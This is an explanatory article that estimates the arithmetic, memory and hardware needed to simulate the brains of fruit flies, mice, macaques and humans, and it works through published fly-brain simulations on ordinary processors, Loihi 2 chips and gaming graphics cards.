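# Compute needed to simulate fly, mouse, macaque and human brains

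## What does it mean for a computer to run a brain?

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to reproduce a brain's activity on a computer by modelling its nerve cells and the connections between them. A model built from the wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain already runs on ordinary computers, and teams with supercomputers have run much cruder models of mouse, monkey and human brains. Whether present hardware is enough for the larger brains depends partly on what counts as running one. The computer solves a set of equations, and researchers choose how much of the biology those equations include.

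### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that passes electrical signals to other cells. It keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, and inputs from other neurons push that voltage up or down. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike along its output fibre. The fibre meets other neurons at synapses, where the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter. This raises the receiving neuron's voltage if the synapse is excitatory and lowers it if the synapse is inhibitory. Some neurons also pass current directly to each other through electrical synapses.

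A connectome is a measured map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and by how many synapses. To make one, researchers stain a brain with heavy metals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the tracing by hand. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents FlyWire, the first such map of a whole adult fly brain, made from a single female. It estimates that the manual correction took around 33 person-years.

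Dorkenwald and colleagues define a connection from neuron A to neuron B as the set of all synapses from A to B, so a nervous system has fewer connections than synapses. Most fly connections have fewer than ten synapses, but the strongest they found has more than 2,400. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a model of another female fly's brain and nerve cord (the insect counterpart of a spinal cord). The model has 11.75 million connections containing 35.7 million synapses, an average of about three per connection.

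The map lacks much of what a modeller needs. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) lists as missing the exact strength of each synapse, its delay, the current it transfers and the electrical properties of each neuron. FlyWire also leaves out electrical synapses, because the images are not sharp enough to identify them. The neuroscientist Eve Marder warns in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that anyone who works from chemical synapses alone may miss many parallel pathways.

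### Two kinds of model neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron reduces a cell to a single voltage. Inputs add up, the voltage leaks back towards a resting level, and on reaching a threshold the model neuron spikes and starts again. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of the whole fly brain from 127,400 of these. For each neuron $i$ the computer solves two equations:

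$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{\tau_m} \qquad\qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau_g}$$

Whenever a neuron $j$ spikes, the computer also adds its weight to the input of every neuron that $j$ contacts:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i + w_{ji}$$

Here $v_i$ is the voltage and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the level to which it returns, −52 millivolts (mV). The membrane time constant $\tau_m$, the product of the membrane's resistance and capacitance, sets how quickly it returns and is 20 milliseconds (ms). The synaptic input $g_i$, also in millivolts, fades with a time constant $\tau_g$ of 5 ms. The weight $w_{ji}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$ multiplied by 0.275 mV, with a plus sign if $j$ is excitatory and a minus sign if it is inhibitory. When the voltage reaches a threshold of −45 mV, the neuron spikes, its voltage resets to −52 mV and its input to zero, and it stays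 silent for 2.2 ms. The spike affects its targets after a delay of 1.8 ms.

One spike through one synapse adds 0.275 mV to $g_i$, but that input fades while the voltage is still climbing, so the voltage peaks only about 0.04 mV higher, some 9 ms later. To cross the 7 mV between rest and threshold, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses at once, which matches the figure in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. Few connections have that many synapses, so most model neurons fire only when many inputs arrive close together.

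All the neurons share the same constants and differ only in their wiring and sign. Shiu and colleagues took every constant except the 0.275 mV from earlier experiments and models of the fly. They set the 0.275 mV by hand so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second produced roughly 80% of maximal firing in a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis.

A real neuron does not have one voltage. It is a branching tree, and a signal can be strong in one branch and barely detectable in another. A multi-compartment neuron divides the tree into connected segments, each with its own voltage and its own ion currents, which are flows of charged atoms through channels in the membrane. In a standard form, the equation for segment $k$ is

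$$C_k \frac{dV_k}{dt} = -I_{\text{ion},k} + I_{\text{syn},k} + \sum_n G_{kn}\,(V_n - V_k)$$

where $C_k$ is the segment's capacitance, $I_{\text{ion},k}$ the current leaving through its channels, $I_{\text{syn},k}$ the current entering through its synapses, and $G_{kn}$ how easily current flows between it and a neighbouring segment $n$. The channels open and close with the voltage, so each type brings further equations of its own. One cell can turn into hundreds of coupled equations where the LIF neuron had two.

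This might matter even for some fly neurons. A visual neuron named CT1, for example, receives input from 5,080 neurons and sends output to 6,399. Dorkenwald and colleagues note that parts of certain large fly neurons work somewhat independently, and suggest that the map should perhaps use such parts as its units instead of whole cells. An LIF model gives CT1 one voltage for all of its branches. Modellers who include the branches have usually simulated fewer neurons. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) discusses the fly model alongside a detailed model of a piece of cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain. The cortex model has 30,190 multi-compartment neurons of 60 shapes, less than a quarter as many neurons as the fly model.

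### Time steps and the real-time factor

A digital computer advances these equations in small jumps of simulated time, called time steps. For example, the voltage of an LIF neuron that is 4 mV above rest and receives no input falls at 4/20, or 0.2 mV per millisecond. With a time step of 0.1 ms, the computer lowers the voltage by 0.02 mV, recalculates the rate and repeats. One second of simulated time takes 10,000 such steps for every neuron. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) used this method and time step to rebuild Shiu and colleagues' model in another simulator.

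The real-time factor is computing time divided by simulated time. At 1 the model keeps pace with the animal, and at 32 it runs 32 times slower. Ye (2026), in *FPGAFly*, ran an LIF model of a male fly's brain and nerve cord on one FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. When Ye fed handwritten digits to the model's visual neurons, simulating 100 ms took 86.83 ms on average, a factor of 0.87. A steady white image raised the time to 108.12 ms and the factor to 1.08. Speed therefore depends on the network's activity as well as its size, so a published factor applies only to the test that produced it.

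A run with a high factor can still be useful. A scientist who wants to examine one second of activity can wait an hour for it, but someone who wants the model to steer a robot cannot wait that long.

### Simulation and emulation

Whether the result is a copy of the brain in any strong sense depends on more than the equations and the speed. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) follows Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) in distinguishing simulation from emulation. A *simulation* produces the same outputs as the original system when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. An *emulation* produces the same outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

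Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

In September 2026, people began posting videos of a male fly's connectome playing video games. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of one, in which the fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, had said that it was overtrained on a single track and did not generalize to others. It made little use of what the fly saw, and its output looked right mostly because of training on that track.

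*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of the report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, sets a minimum standard for a model to be a candidate for emulation. The model must cover approximately all neurons, follow an accurate connectome, include a diversity of cell types, use at least point neurons (single-voltage models such as the LIF neuron) and work on the timescale of spikes. A model that meets this standard may still not be faithful, which depends on how closely its predictions fit measurements. The threshold for "whole brain" has also changed, from 90% of the neurons in the original report to 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume in the web edition. Shiu and colleagues' model has 127,400 neurons, about 91% of the number in the later FlyWire release, so it meets only the original threshold. Whichever threshold is used, its identical neurons don't meet the cell-type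 requirement, and it is best described as a simulation.

How much compute is needed depends heavily on the "chosen level of biophysical detail" in the definition. If modeling each neuron with a single voltage captures what matters, an emulation needs far less compute than if it must include every branch and ion channel. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the required level of detail as an open question that only experiments can settle.

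### How large the brains are

The mouse and human neuron counts in the table come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The macaque count comes from Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, who published it in 2007 for a rhesus macaque. The male fly's neurons are those that Berg, Beckett and colleagues identified and corrected in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025).

| Nervous system | Neurons | Synapses | Complete connectome? |
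|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly, female: brain | 139,255 | 54.5 million mapped | Yes |
| Fruit fly, male: brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | about 125 million mapped | Yes |
| Mouse: brain | about 70 million | roughly 210–230 billion (extrapolated) | No; the largest dense map covers 1 mm³ of visual cortex |
| Macaque: brain | about 6.4 billion | no measured total | No |
| Human: brain | about 86 billion | 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (estimates) | No; the largest map covers about 1 mm³ of temporal cortex |

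The mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as the female fly's, and the human brain about 600,000 times as many. Synapse counts for mammals are much less certain. The mouse total is calculated by multiplying about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre by a brain volume of 420 to 460 mm³, which assumes that the density is the same everywhere. For the human brain, Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of 1,000 trillion synapses, while *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a whole-brain simulator at the scale of 100 trillion, a tenfold difference in the number of synapses a computer has to handle.

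The maps of mammalian brains cover small volumes and are mostly uncorrected. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have corrected only a small fraction of the neurons. The human sample is 0.00007% of a brain, and people have fully corrected 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

For the fly, there are several precise synapse counts, and they differ. Software detected around 130 million synapses in the female's brain. Of these, 54.5 million run between neurons that people have corrected, and many of the rest end on thin twigs that nobody has yet attached to a cell. Wang and colleagues merged all the synapses that link the same two neurons in the same direction, which leaves about 15 million connections. Merging doesn't change how an LIF model behaves, because ten synapses that act on a single voltage with the same delay have the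 same effect as one synapse ten times as strong. In a multi-compartment model, it would lose the information about where on the cell each synapse sits.

The smallest counts leave out connections with few synapses. Software makes mistakes in detecting synapses, so a connection based on only one or two may not exist. Dorkenwald and colleagues therefore count only connections of at least five synapses in their analyses, which leaves 2.7 million. Totals of about 5 million fall between that figure and the unfiltered 15 million, as they would with a lower threshold. Inconsistent wording adds to the confusion. Science News, in *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly's brain* (2024), used "connections" for the synapses, and Wang and colleagues at one point use "synapses" for the 15 million connections.

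The threshold can change what a model does. Shiu and colleagues' released model keeps every connection. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (Asis, 2026) dropped connections with fewer than five synapses and trained the model to avoid an odour. The training shifted the balance between the model's avoidance and approach neurons by 10.96 spikes per second, compared with 29.25 when the weak connections were restored.

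The male fly's larger total was counted in a similar way. Berg and colleagues detected 312 million synaptic contacts, 40.1% of which have both ends on corrected neurons. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports these 125 million contacts, and merging them leaves 25.6 million connections. A "complete" connectome therefore includes all the neurons but leaves out many of the synapses.

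Neuron counts also change. FlyWire's count rose from 127,978 to 139,255 between releases as people corrected more of the map, according to Virtual Fly Brain's *How many neurons are in the fly brain?*. The same page cites a study that dissolved fly brains, counted the cell nuclei and estimated about 199,000 neurons. Nobody has explained the gap. It is tiny compared with the difference between fly and mouse, but it means the neuron count is uncertain even for the best-mapped brain in the table.

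Researchers treat the smaller brains as steps towards the human one because they can map a small brain completely and record from much of it. This lets them find out which biological details a model needs before anyone pays for a model of a mammalian brain. The human brain, with 86 billion neurons, is still too large to map completely.

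## How do arithmetic and memory needs grow from fly to human?

The counts of neurons and synapses are enough for a first estimate of the arithmetic and memory needed to simulate each brain. The calculation is mostly multiplication. Arithmetic is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is a basic step such as an addition or a multiplication. The largest machines run at petaFLOP/s ($10^{15}$ FLOP/s) or exaFLOP/s ($10^{18}$ FLOP/s) speeds and have many terabytes (TB, $10^{12}$ bytes) or petabytes (PB, $10^{15}$ bytes) of memory.

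### Arithmetic

The neurons' share of the work is

$$W_{\text{neurons}} = N \times f \times c$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons, $f$ the number of time steps per simulated second and $c$ the number of operations in one update. A step of 0.1 ms makes $f$ equal to 10,000. For the fly model of Shiu and colleagues, $c$ is easy to count. With the voltage measured from its resting level, their two equations become

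$$v \leftarrow v + 0.005\,(g - v) \qquad\qquad g \leftarrow 0.98\,g$$

in which 0.005 is the time step divided by the membrane time constant (0.1/20), and 0.98 is one minus the time step divided by the synaptic one (1 − 0.1/5). The first line takes a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition, and the second takes one multiplication. Comparing the voltage with the threshold makes five operations, or 50,000 per neuron per simulated second.

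That is 50 operations per millisecond. Zanichelli and colleagues cite 4 to 40 for LIF neurons, and with a 1 ms step the count here would fall to five, near the bottom of their range. The more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the sodium and potassium currents behind each spike, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. A cell with five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments could therefore need around 5,000, a hundred times as many as the LIF neuron.

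A program can handle synapses in two ways. A time-based program visits every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. An event-driven program visits a synapse only when the neuron on its sending side fires. If there are $S$ synapses, each visit takes $d$ operations and the average neuron fires $r$ times per second, the work is

$$W_{\text{time-based}} = S \times f \times d \qquad\qquad W_{\text{event-driven}} = S \times r \times d$$

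The fly model mixes the two methods. It updates the neurons at every time step but adds a synapse's weight only after a spike. This takes one addition, so $d$ is 1. At 10 spikes per second, a time-based program would process each synapse 1,000 times as often as an event-driven one. Halving the time step would double the time-based program's computation but leave the event-driven program's synapse computation unchanged. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that event-driven synapses reduce overall computation by anywhere from a couple of orders of magnitude to several.

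Time-based updating is still used partly because of the hardware. Neuroscientists have begun to run simulations on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of calculations in parallel. Wang and colleagues note that GPUs are much better suited to dense, uniform networks, and an event-driven program gives them scattered work that changes from moment to moment. Zanichelli and colleagues found that the software neuroscientists run on GPUs still mostly lacks event-driven operations. Event-driven updating also suits some models poorly. The currents in a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron change continuously, so the computer has to keep updating it between spikes. In a densely connected network with high firing rates, the computation needed to track all the events could cancel out the saving.

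### Memory

The memory for synapses is

$$M = S \times b$$

where $b$ is the number of bytes per synapse. A lean value is 8 bytes, four for the weight and four for a number identifying the receiving neuron. Wang and colleagues' figure of 1 PB for the human brain is leaner still. It allows one byte for each of $10^{15}$ weights and nothing to record where the synapses lead.

Working software uses more memory per synapse. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, tested a GPU version of NEST, a simulator for large networks of point neurons. They put 2.53 billion synapses on each 64 GB GPU, so each synapse took at most about 25 bytes. The true figure is lower because the memory also held tables for routing spikes and any unused space. They also built the network with 1.5 times as many synapses per GPU, which reduces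 the upper limit to about 17 bytes.

Neurons need far less memory than synapses. An LIF neuron needs a voltage, an input and a timer for its silent period, which take 12 bytes if each number takes four. At that size, 86 billion neurons take about 1 TB, while $10^{14}$ synapses at 8 bytes each take 800 TB. Golosio and colleagues likewise found that the number of connections sets peak memory use in very large models, with a negligible effect from the neurons' parameters. They expect the same to hold for multi-compartment neurons.

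A shortage of memory is also harder to work around than a shortage of arithmetic. A computer with a hundredth of the FLOP/s needed for real time can still run the model at a hundredth of real-time speed, but a computer without enough memory cannot hold the model at all. A simulation can avoid storing synapses by regenerating them from a random seed whenever they are needed to deliver a spike. This works only for synapses that were generated by a random rule, so a measured connectome still has to be stored.

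### Four brains worked through

The table uses these formulas for LIF neurons running in real time, with a time step of 0.1 ms, a firing rate of 10 spikes per second, five operations per neuron update and one per synapse visit. Golosio and colleagues give about 10 spikes per second as the upper end for neurons in the cortex, and their test network fired at around eight. Activity in the fly model can be far sparser. When Wang and colleagues stimulated its sugar-sensing neurons, only a few hundred of its roughly 140,000 neurons responded.

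The synapse counts need more assumptions than the neuron counts:

- The fly has 15 million connections after merging, because that is what the LIF model computes.
- The mouse figure is the middle of the 210 to 230 billion extrapolated from synapse density.
- Nobody has measured a total for the macaque, so its figure borrows the mouse's average of about 3,100 synapses per neuron.
- The human brain has two rows, for the low and high published estimates.

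| Brain | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron work (FLOP/s) | Synapse work, time-based (FLOP/s) | Synapse work, event-driven (FLOP/s) | Memory at 8 bytes | Memory at 25 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | $1.5 \times 10^{7}$ | $7 \times 10^{9}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{11}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{8}$ | 0.12 GB | 0.38 GB |
| Mouse | $7 \times 10^{7}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{11}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{12}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{15}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{12}$ | 1.8 TB | 5.5 TB |
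| Macaque | $6.4 \times 10^{9}$ | $2 \times 10^{13}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ | $2 \times 10^{17}$ | $2 \times 10^{14}$ | 160 TB | 500 TB |
| Human, low | $8.6 \times 10^{10}$ | $10^{14}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{15}$ | $10^{18}$ | $10^{15}$ | 0.8 PB | 2.5 PB |
| Human, high | $8.6 \times 10^{10}$ | $10^{15}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{15}$ | $10^{19}$ | $10^{16}$ | 8 PB | 25 PB |

The macaque row is the least certain. Golosio and colleagues also ran a model of macaque visual cortex with natural densities of neurons and synapses, which has about 5,900 synapses per neuron. Applying that ratio to the whole brain would nearly double the arithmetic and memory needed for the macaque's synapses. For the human brain, the low row is closer to the best guess of Maximilian Schons, who led the project behind the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, he suggests an average of about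 2,000 synapses per neuron, or $1.7 \times 10^{14}$ in total.

From fly to human, neuron work grows about 600,000-fold, as the number of neurons does. Synapse work and memory grow more, by 7 million to 67 million times, because mammalian neurons have more connections. A fly neuron sends about 108 merged connections on average, while a mouse neuron has about 3,100 synapses. Part of that difference arises because the fly figure merges all the synapses from one neuron to another into a single connection, which nobody can do for a brain without a connectome. Using the fly's 54.5 million unmerged synapses would multiply its synapse work and memory by about 3.6.

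In a time-based simulation, synapses account for over 95% of the arithmetic in the fly and over 99% in the three mammals. In an event-driven simulation, neurons account for about 98% of the fly's arithmetic and more than half of the mouse's. Synapses overtake neurons once the number of synapses per neuron, multiplied by the firing rate, exceeds 50,000. At 10 spikes per second, that requires more than 5,000 synapses per neuron, which only the high human row has. Zanichelli and colleagues nevertheless write that synaptic events account for most of the computation. That would be true of all three mammals if each event took five operations instead of one, as it might with a more realistic synapse. More detailed neurons would have the opposite effect, because five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments per cell would multiply the neuron column by about a hundred.

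Synapses take up most of the memory in simulations of all four brains, with either way of updating. A machine's advertised number of neurons can therefore overstate how much of a brain it can simulate. Hala Point, a system of brain-inspired Intel chips at Sandia National Laboratories, supports over 1.15 billion neurons, enough for 16 mouse brains, but its 128 billion synapses are less than 60% of the number in one mouse brain.

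### Published hardware estimates

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain would take between $10^{15}$ and $10^{30}$ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues narrowed the question by estimating the requirements of two specific models. The first, which they call a simplified lower bound, has leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neurons and synapses whose effect rises and fades smoothly after each spike. The second, which they call "moderately complex", has five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and synapses that temporarily weaken or strengthen with repeated use. Both leave out mechanisms such as long-term learning, so neither is an upper bound. The figures cover only running a model, not fitting it to data.

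For time-based updating, they concluded that one modern GPU could simulate the fly brain and that the mouse brain would probably need a relatively small cluster of them. The human brain would need a very large cluster, but clusters that large already existed. Their example was Colossus, which the AI company xAI had built from 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, with a theoretical peak above 100 exaFLOP/s. The memory estimates led to the same three sizes of machine.

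In the web edition of their report, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s and 1 to 2 TB of memory, and that a human brain takes about 10 exaFLOP/s and 1 to 3 PB. Their memory figure for the mouse is close to the 8-byte column, and their figure for the human is close to what Schons's 2,000 synapses per neuron would need. Their arithmetic figures are a few times higher than the table's time-based figures for the same numbers of synapses, as expected if each synapse visit takes a few operations instead of one.

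In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates from these totals that simulating the simplest possible neurons would take about 20 GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a human. Divided evenly, the mouse total is 50 to 100 GB of memory and 250 to 500 teraFLOP/s ($10^{12}$ FLOP/s) per GPU. Each GPU in Colossus has a theoretical peak of about 1,000 teraFLOP/s, which would leave some room for the arithmetic, but it might not have enough memory. At 25 bytes per synapse, the mouse would need 5.5 TB and roughly three times as many GPUs.

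Schons's guide gives a much lower figure for the mouse's arithmetic, around 0.1 petaFLOP/s, with the same 1 to 2 TB of memory. Schons doesn't explain the difference, but it is probably due to event-driven updating. The guide's estimate is 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per mouse neuron. Updating a neuron's 3,100 synapses 10,000 times a second would take 31 million FLOP/s even at one operation per update, so the lower figure is very unlikely to be for a time-based simulation with a step of 0.1 ms. Schons points out that a single Blackwell Ultra GPU could do the arithmetic in this estimate but has only 288 GB of memory. Holding the mouse's synapses at 8 bytes each would take seven of these GPUs.

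All of these figures also compare a model's needs with a machine's theoretical peak. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that real speed depends on the software, how fast data moves and how much of the hardware stays busy. A brain model is unlikely to come near the peak. Chips reach it when doing arithmetic on dense blocks of numbers, but Wang and colleagues describe real neural wiring as sparse, irregular and poorly suited to methods designed for such arithmetic.

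### The growing gap between arithmetic and memory

To add one synaptic weight, a chip has to fetch the weight from memory, and fetching has improved much more slowly than adding, a gap engineers call the memory wall. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has grown about 3 times every two years, compared with 1.6 times for memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory) and 1.4 times for the links between chips. Over twenty years, those rates compound to about 59,000 times for arithmetic, 110 times for memory bandwidth and 29 times for the links.

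Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Japan's Earth Simulator had 41 teraFLOP/s and 10 TB of memory in 2004. El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, has 1.74 exaFLOP/s and 5.4 PB, which is 42,400 times the arithmetic speed but only 540 times the memory. Memory per FLOP/s therefore fell from about 0.24 bytes to about 0.003.

On the table's assumptions, an event-driven LIF model of the human brain needs 0.15 to 0.56 bytes of memory per FLOP/s, even at 8 bytes per synapse. It would use less than 1% of El Capitan's peak FLOP/s. Its synapses would fit in El Capitan's memory if there are $10^{14}$ of them (0.8 to 2.5 PB), but not if there are $10^{15}$ (8 to 25 PB). For these models, the uncertainty in the human synapse count therefore matters more than any shortage of FLOP/s.

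### Traffic between chips

A network twice as large can run more slowly on twice as many chips when neurons on different chips connect to each other. Each spike then has to travel to every chip that holds one of its targets, and the number of spikes each chip receives can grow with the size of the whole network. The formulas suggest that the speed will stay the same, because they count the same amount of work for each chip.

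In Golosio and colleagues' test network, each neuron receives 11,250 synapses from neurons chosen at random across the whole network, and each GPU holds 225,000 neurons. They ran it on 128 to 1,024 GPUs, adding neurons in proportion. Even with 1,024 GPUs, the average neuron has about 11 synapses on each GPU, so nearly every GPU has to receive nearly every spike. At eight spikes per second per neuron, the smallest network's 28.8 million neurons produce about 230 million spikes per simulated second, and the largest network's 230.4 million produce about 1.8 billion. Each GPU in the largest network therefore has to process eight times as many incoming spikes, although it holds the same number of neurons and synapses.

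The routing tables grow as well, because each GPU needs an entry for every outside neuron that connects to one of its own. In the team's most memory-saving setting, the growth levels off at around 12,000 GPUs. Beyond that point, GPUs outnumber the inputs per neuron, and a typical neuron no longer has a target on every GPU. The team estimated this by building only the parts of the larger networks that a few GPUs would hold, without running them.

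The time chips take to exchange spikes also limits simulation speed. Chips don't have to exchange spikes at every time step, because a spike takes a while to reach its target. In the fly model this delay is 1.8 ms, so in one of their simulations Wang and colleagues could exchange spikes once per millisecond and make ten updates between exchanges. Running that in real time would still require 1,000 exchanges per second. Adding chips doesn't shorten the minimum time each exchange takes, and no chip can continue until the spikes it depends on have arrived. A 2020 analysis by Cremonesi and colleagues, cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, found that this communication delay and memory bandwidth were the main bottlenecks for every type of neuron model it covered, especially when there were many neurons with many inputs. Golosio and colleagues also identify spike exchange as the main bottleneck for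 large networks of point neurons.

Simulating a real brain might cause less traffic between GPUs than simulating a random network. In the cortex, many connections extend only a few hundred micrometres, and only a limited fraction of neurons project to distant areas. If each GPU held one patch of tissue, most spikes could stay on the GPU where they began. Golosio and colleagues suggest handling local and long-range connections separately for this reason, but users of their software still have to assign neurons to GPUs themselves.

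Real wiring is also uneven, which makes it harder to divide among processor cores. Most neurons in the fly model have a modest number of connections, but one receives 10,356 and another sends 9,783. Wang and colleagues found that giving each core the same number of neurons worked badly, because a few heavily connected neurons can fill one core's memory while other cores have memory left over.

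## What hardware does a whole fly brain need?

An event-driven LIF model of the fly brain needs about 7 billion operations per simulated second and 0.12 GB of memory, so in theory an ordinary laptop can run it in real time. In practice, people have run nearly the same model at speeds from 300 times slower than real time to 80 times faster, depending on the software, the hardware and how many neurons were firing.

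### From wiring diagram to running model

Almost all of these runs use the model by Shiu and colleagues or a close copy. The size of each weight is based on the connectome's synapse count, and its sign is based on separate software that predicts each synapse's neurotransmitter from the electron-microscope images. Shiu and colleagues made all of a neuron's output synapses inhibitory if more than half of them appeared to release GABA or glutamate, and excitatory otherwise.

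Some of the signs (excitatory or inhibitory) are guesses. About 24% of the neurons are predicted to release glutamate, which can excite or inhibit in flies, and nobody can yet predict which it does across a whole brain. The model treats neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, about 7% of the total, as excitatory and leaves out the slower changes these substances cause.

Building the model took very little computing because Shiu and colleagues had only one constant to set. By comparison, a fly model they mention that was trained as a deep neural network has 734 free parameters. The constant also did not have to be exact, since at least 90% of 164 predictions stayed the same when they raised or lowered it by 30% and adjusted the sensory input to compensate.

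The model is also silent until stimulated, because every neuron has a baseline firing rate of zero. In the sugar test, which stimulates only the sugar-sensing neurons, neurons across the whole network average about 0.1 spikes per second. A living brain has ongoing activity, so a more realistic model would have to deliver more spikes.

Even so, the original runs were slow. Shiu and colleagues used Brian 2, a widely used simulator written for flexibility, and needed about five minutes on one processor thread for each simulated second. The stimulation is random, so they ran every experiment 30 times. To find which neurons matter for feeding, they silenced each of the 200 most active neurons in turn. At five minutes per run, screening all 200 at a single stimulation rate takes 500 hours on one thread, though a lab can divide the runs among many threads.

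### Ordinary processors and Loihi 2

Wang and colleagues later ran the sugar test in Brian 2 nearly 70 times faster, taking 4.42 seconds per simulated second. Neither paper explains the difference. Brian 2 can generate slower or faster code for the same model depending on its settings, and the earlier five minutes may include time for setting up the network, so the speedup doesn't necessarily mean the hardware was much better.

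To test how speed depends on activity, they also made every neuron fire at random at a chosen average rate and weakened the synapses so that these spikes could not set off others. The computer still had to deliver each spike to all of its targets. The table gives the real-time factors for Brian 2, for the STACS simulator running as eight parallel processes, and for 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips.

| Average firing rate (spikes per second) | Brian 2 | STACS | Loihi 2, 0.1 ms steps | Loihi 2, 1 ms steps |
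|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.1 (sugar test) | 4.42 | 2.66 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 10.1 | 4.78 | 0.19 | 0.096 |
| 5 | 10.7 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 1.75 | 1.41 |
| 40 | 14.0 | 25.7 | 5.79 | 4.80 |

Brian 2 slows by only 38% between 0.5 and 40 spikes per second, while delivering 80 times as many spikes. This fits the earlier estimate that updating neurons accounts for nearly all of the fly's arithmetic. Spikes probably also explain little of the jump from 4.42 to 10.1 times slower than real time, because the second test also needs a random number for every neuron at every step. The usual range of 4.4 to 14 times therefore combines two different tests.

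Loihi 2 is a neuromorphic chip, one whose design borrows from the brain. It has many small cores that store their own neurons and synapses in local memory and send each other spikes. Quiet neurons need little computation, and the running time depends mostly on the number of spikes. The chip keeps up with real time at an average of 5 spikes per second but not at 10. It is 82 times faster than Brian 2 in the sugar test, but only 2.4 times faster at 40 spikes per second. Lengthening the time step to 1 ms makes the sugar test run more than four times faster, but it cuts the running time by only 17% at the highest rate, where the chip spends most of its time delivering spikes.

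Wang and colleagues took these timings with the chips' spike counters turned off, because the counters slow the network down significantly. Runs that record spikes would therefore take longer.

It is hard to say which row of the table best represents a working fly brain. The answer can depend on details of the model as well as the stimulus. In the model from *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, which reuses the constants of Shiu and colleagues unchanged, a weak odour signal set off a loop of activity that continued after the signal stopped. It left 67% of the Kenyon cells active. These neurons are involved in learning about odours, and in a real fly 5 to 10% of them respond to an odour.

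Fitting the connectome onto Loihi 2 was harder than making the simulation run fast. Each core has 128 KB for synapses, too little to list all the inputs of the most heavily connected neurons. Wang and colleagues first limited every neuron to 4,096 incoming connections, sampling and rescaling the rest, and the result took up 20 chips. They then kept all the connections by having inputs with the same weight share one stored entry. Most weights in the model are small whole numbers before scaling, and many are 1 or −1, so if 3,000 neurons contact the same neuron with a weight of 1, the core can store that weight once. With this method, no neuron needed more than 165 entries, even the one with 10,356 inputs, and the connectome fitted on 12 chips.

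With this method, a neuron has to send a separate message to each target when it spikes. Neurons that share an entry also cannot have their weights changed individually, so the method mainly suits a brain that does not learn. The team also had to cap 1,091 very strong connections, 0.007% of the total, which made some neurons fire slightly more than in Brian 2.

### Desktop graphics cards

A gaming computer can also simulate the fly's brain in real time. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) documents a personal project that runs a model of the male fly's brain and nerve cord with the constants of Shiu and colleagues. A webcam provides the visual input, and the model's 815 motor neurons control a grid of lights and a small walking machine. In each cycle, the computer reads the sensors, advances the model by 20 ms and sends out commands. A cycle takes about 85 ms on the processor, a real-time factor of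 4.3. On an Nvidia RTX 3070 Ti, a gaming card from 2021, it takes about 14 ms, a factor of 0.7. The page doesn't report how many neurons were firing, so these figures are less informative than a controlled benchmark, but the card is fast enough for the machine to respond to a live camera.

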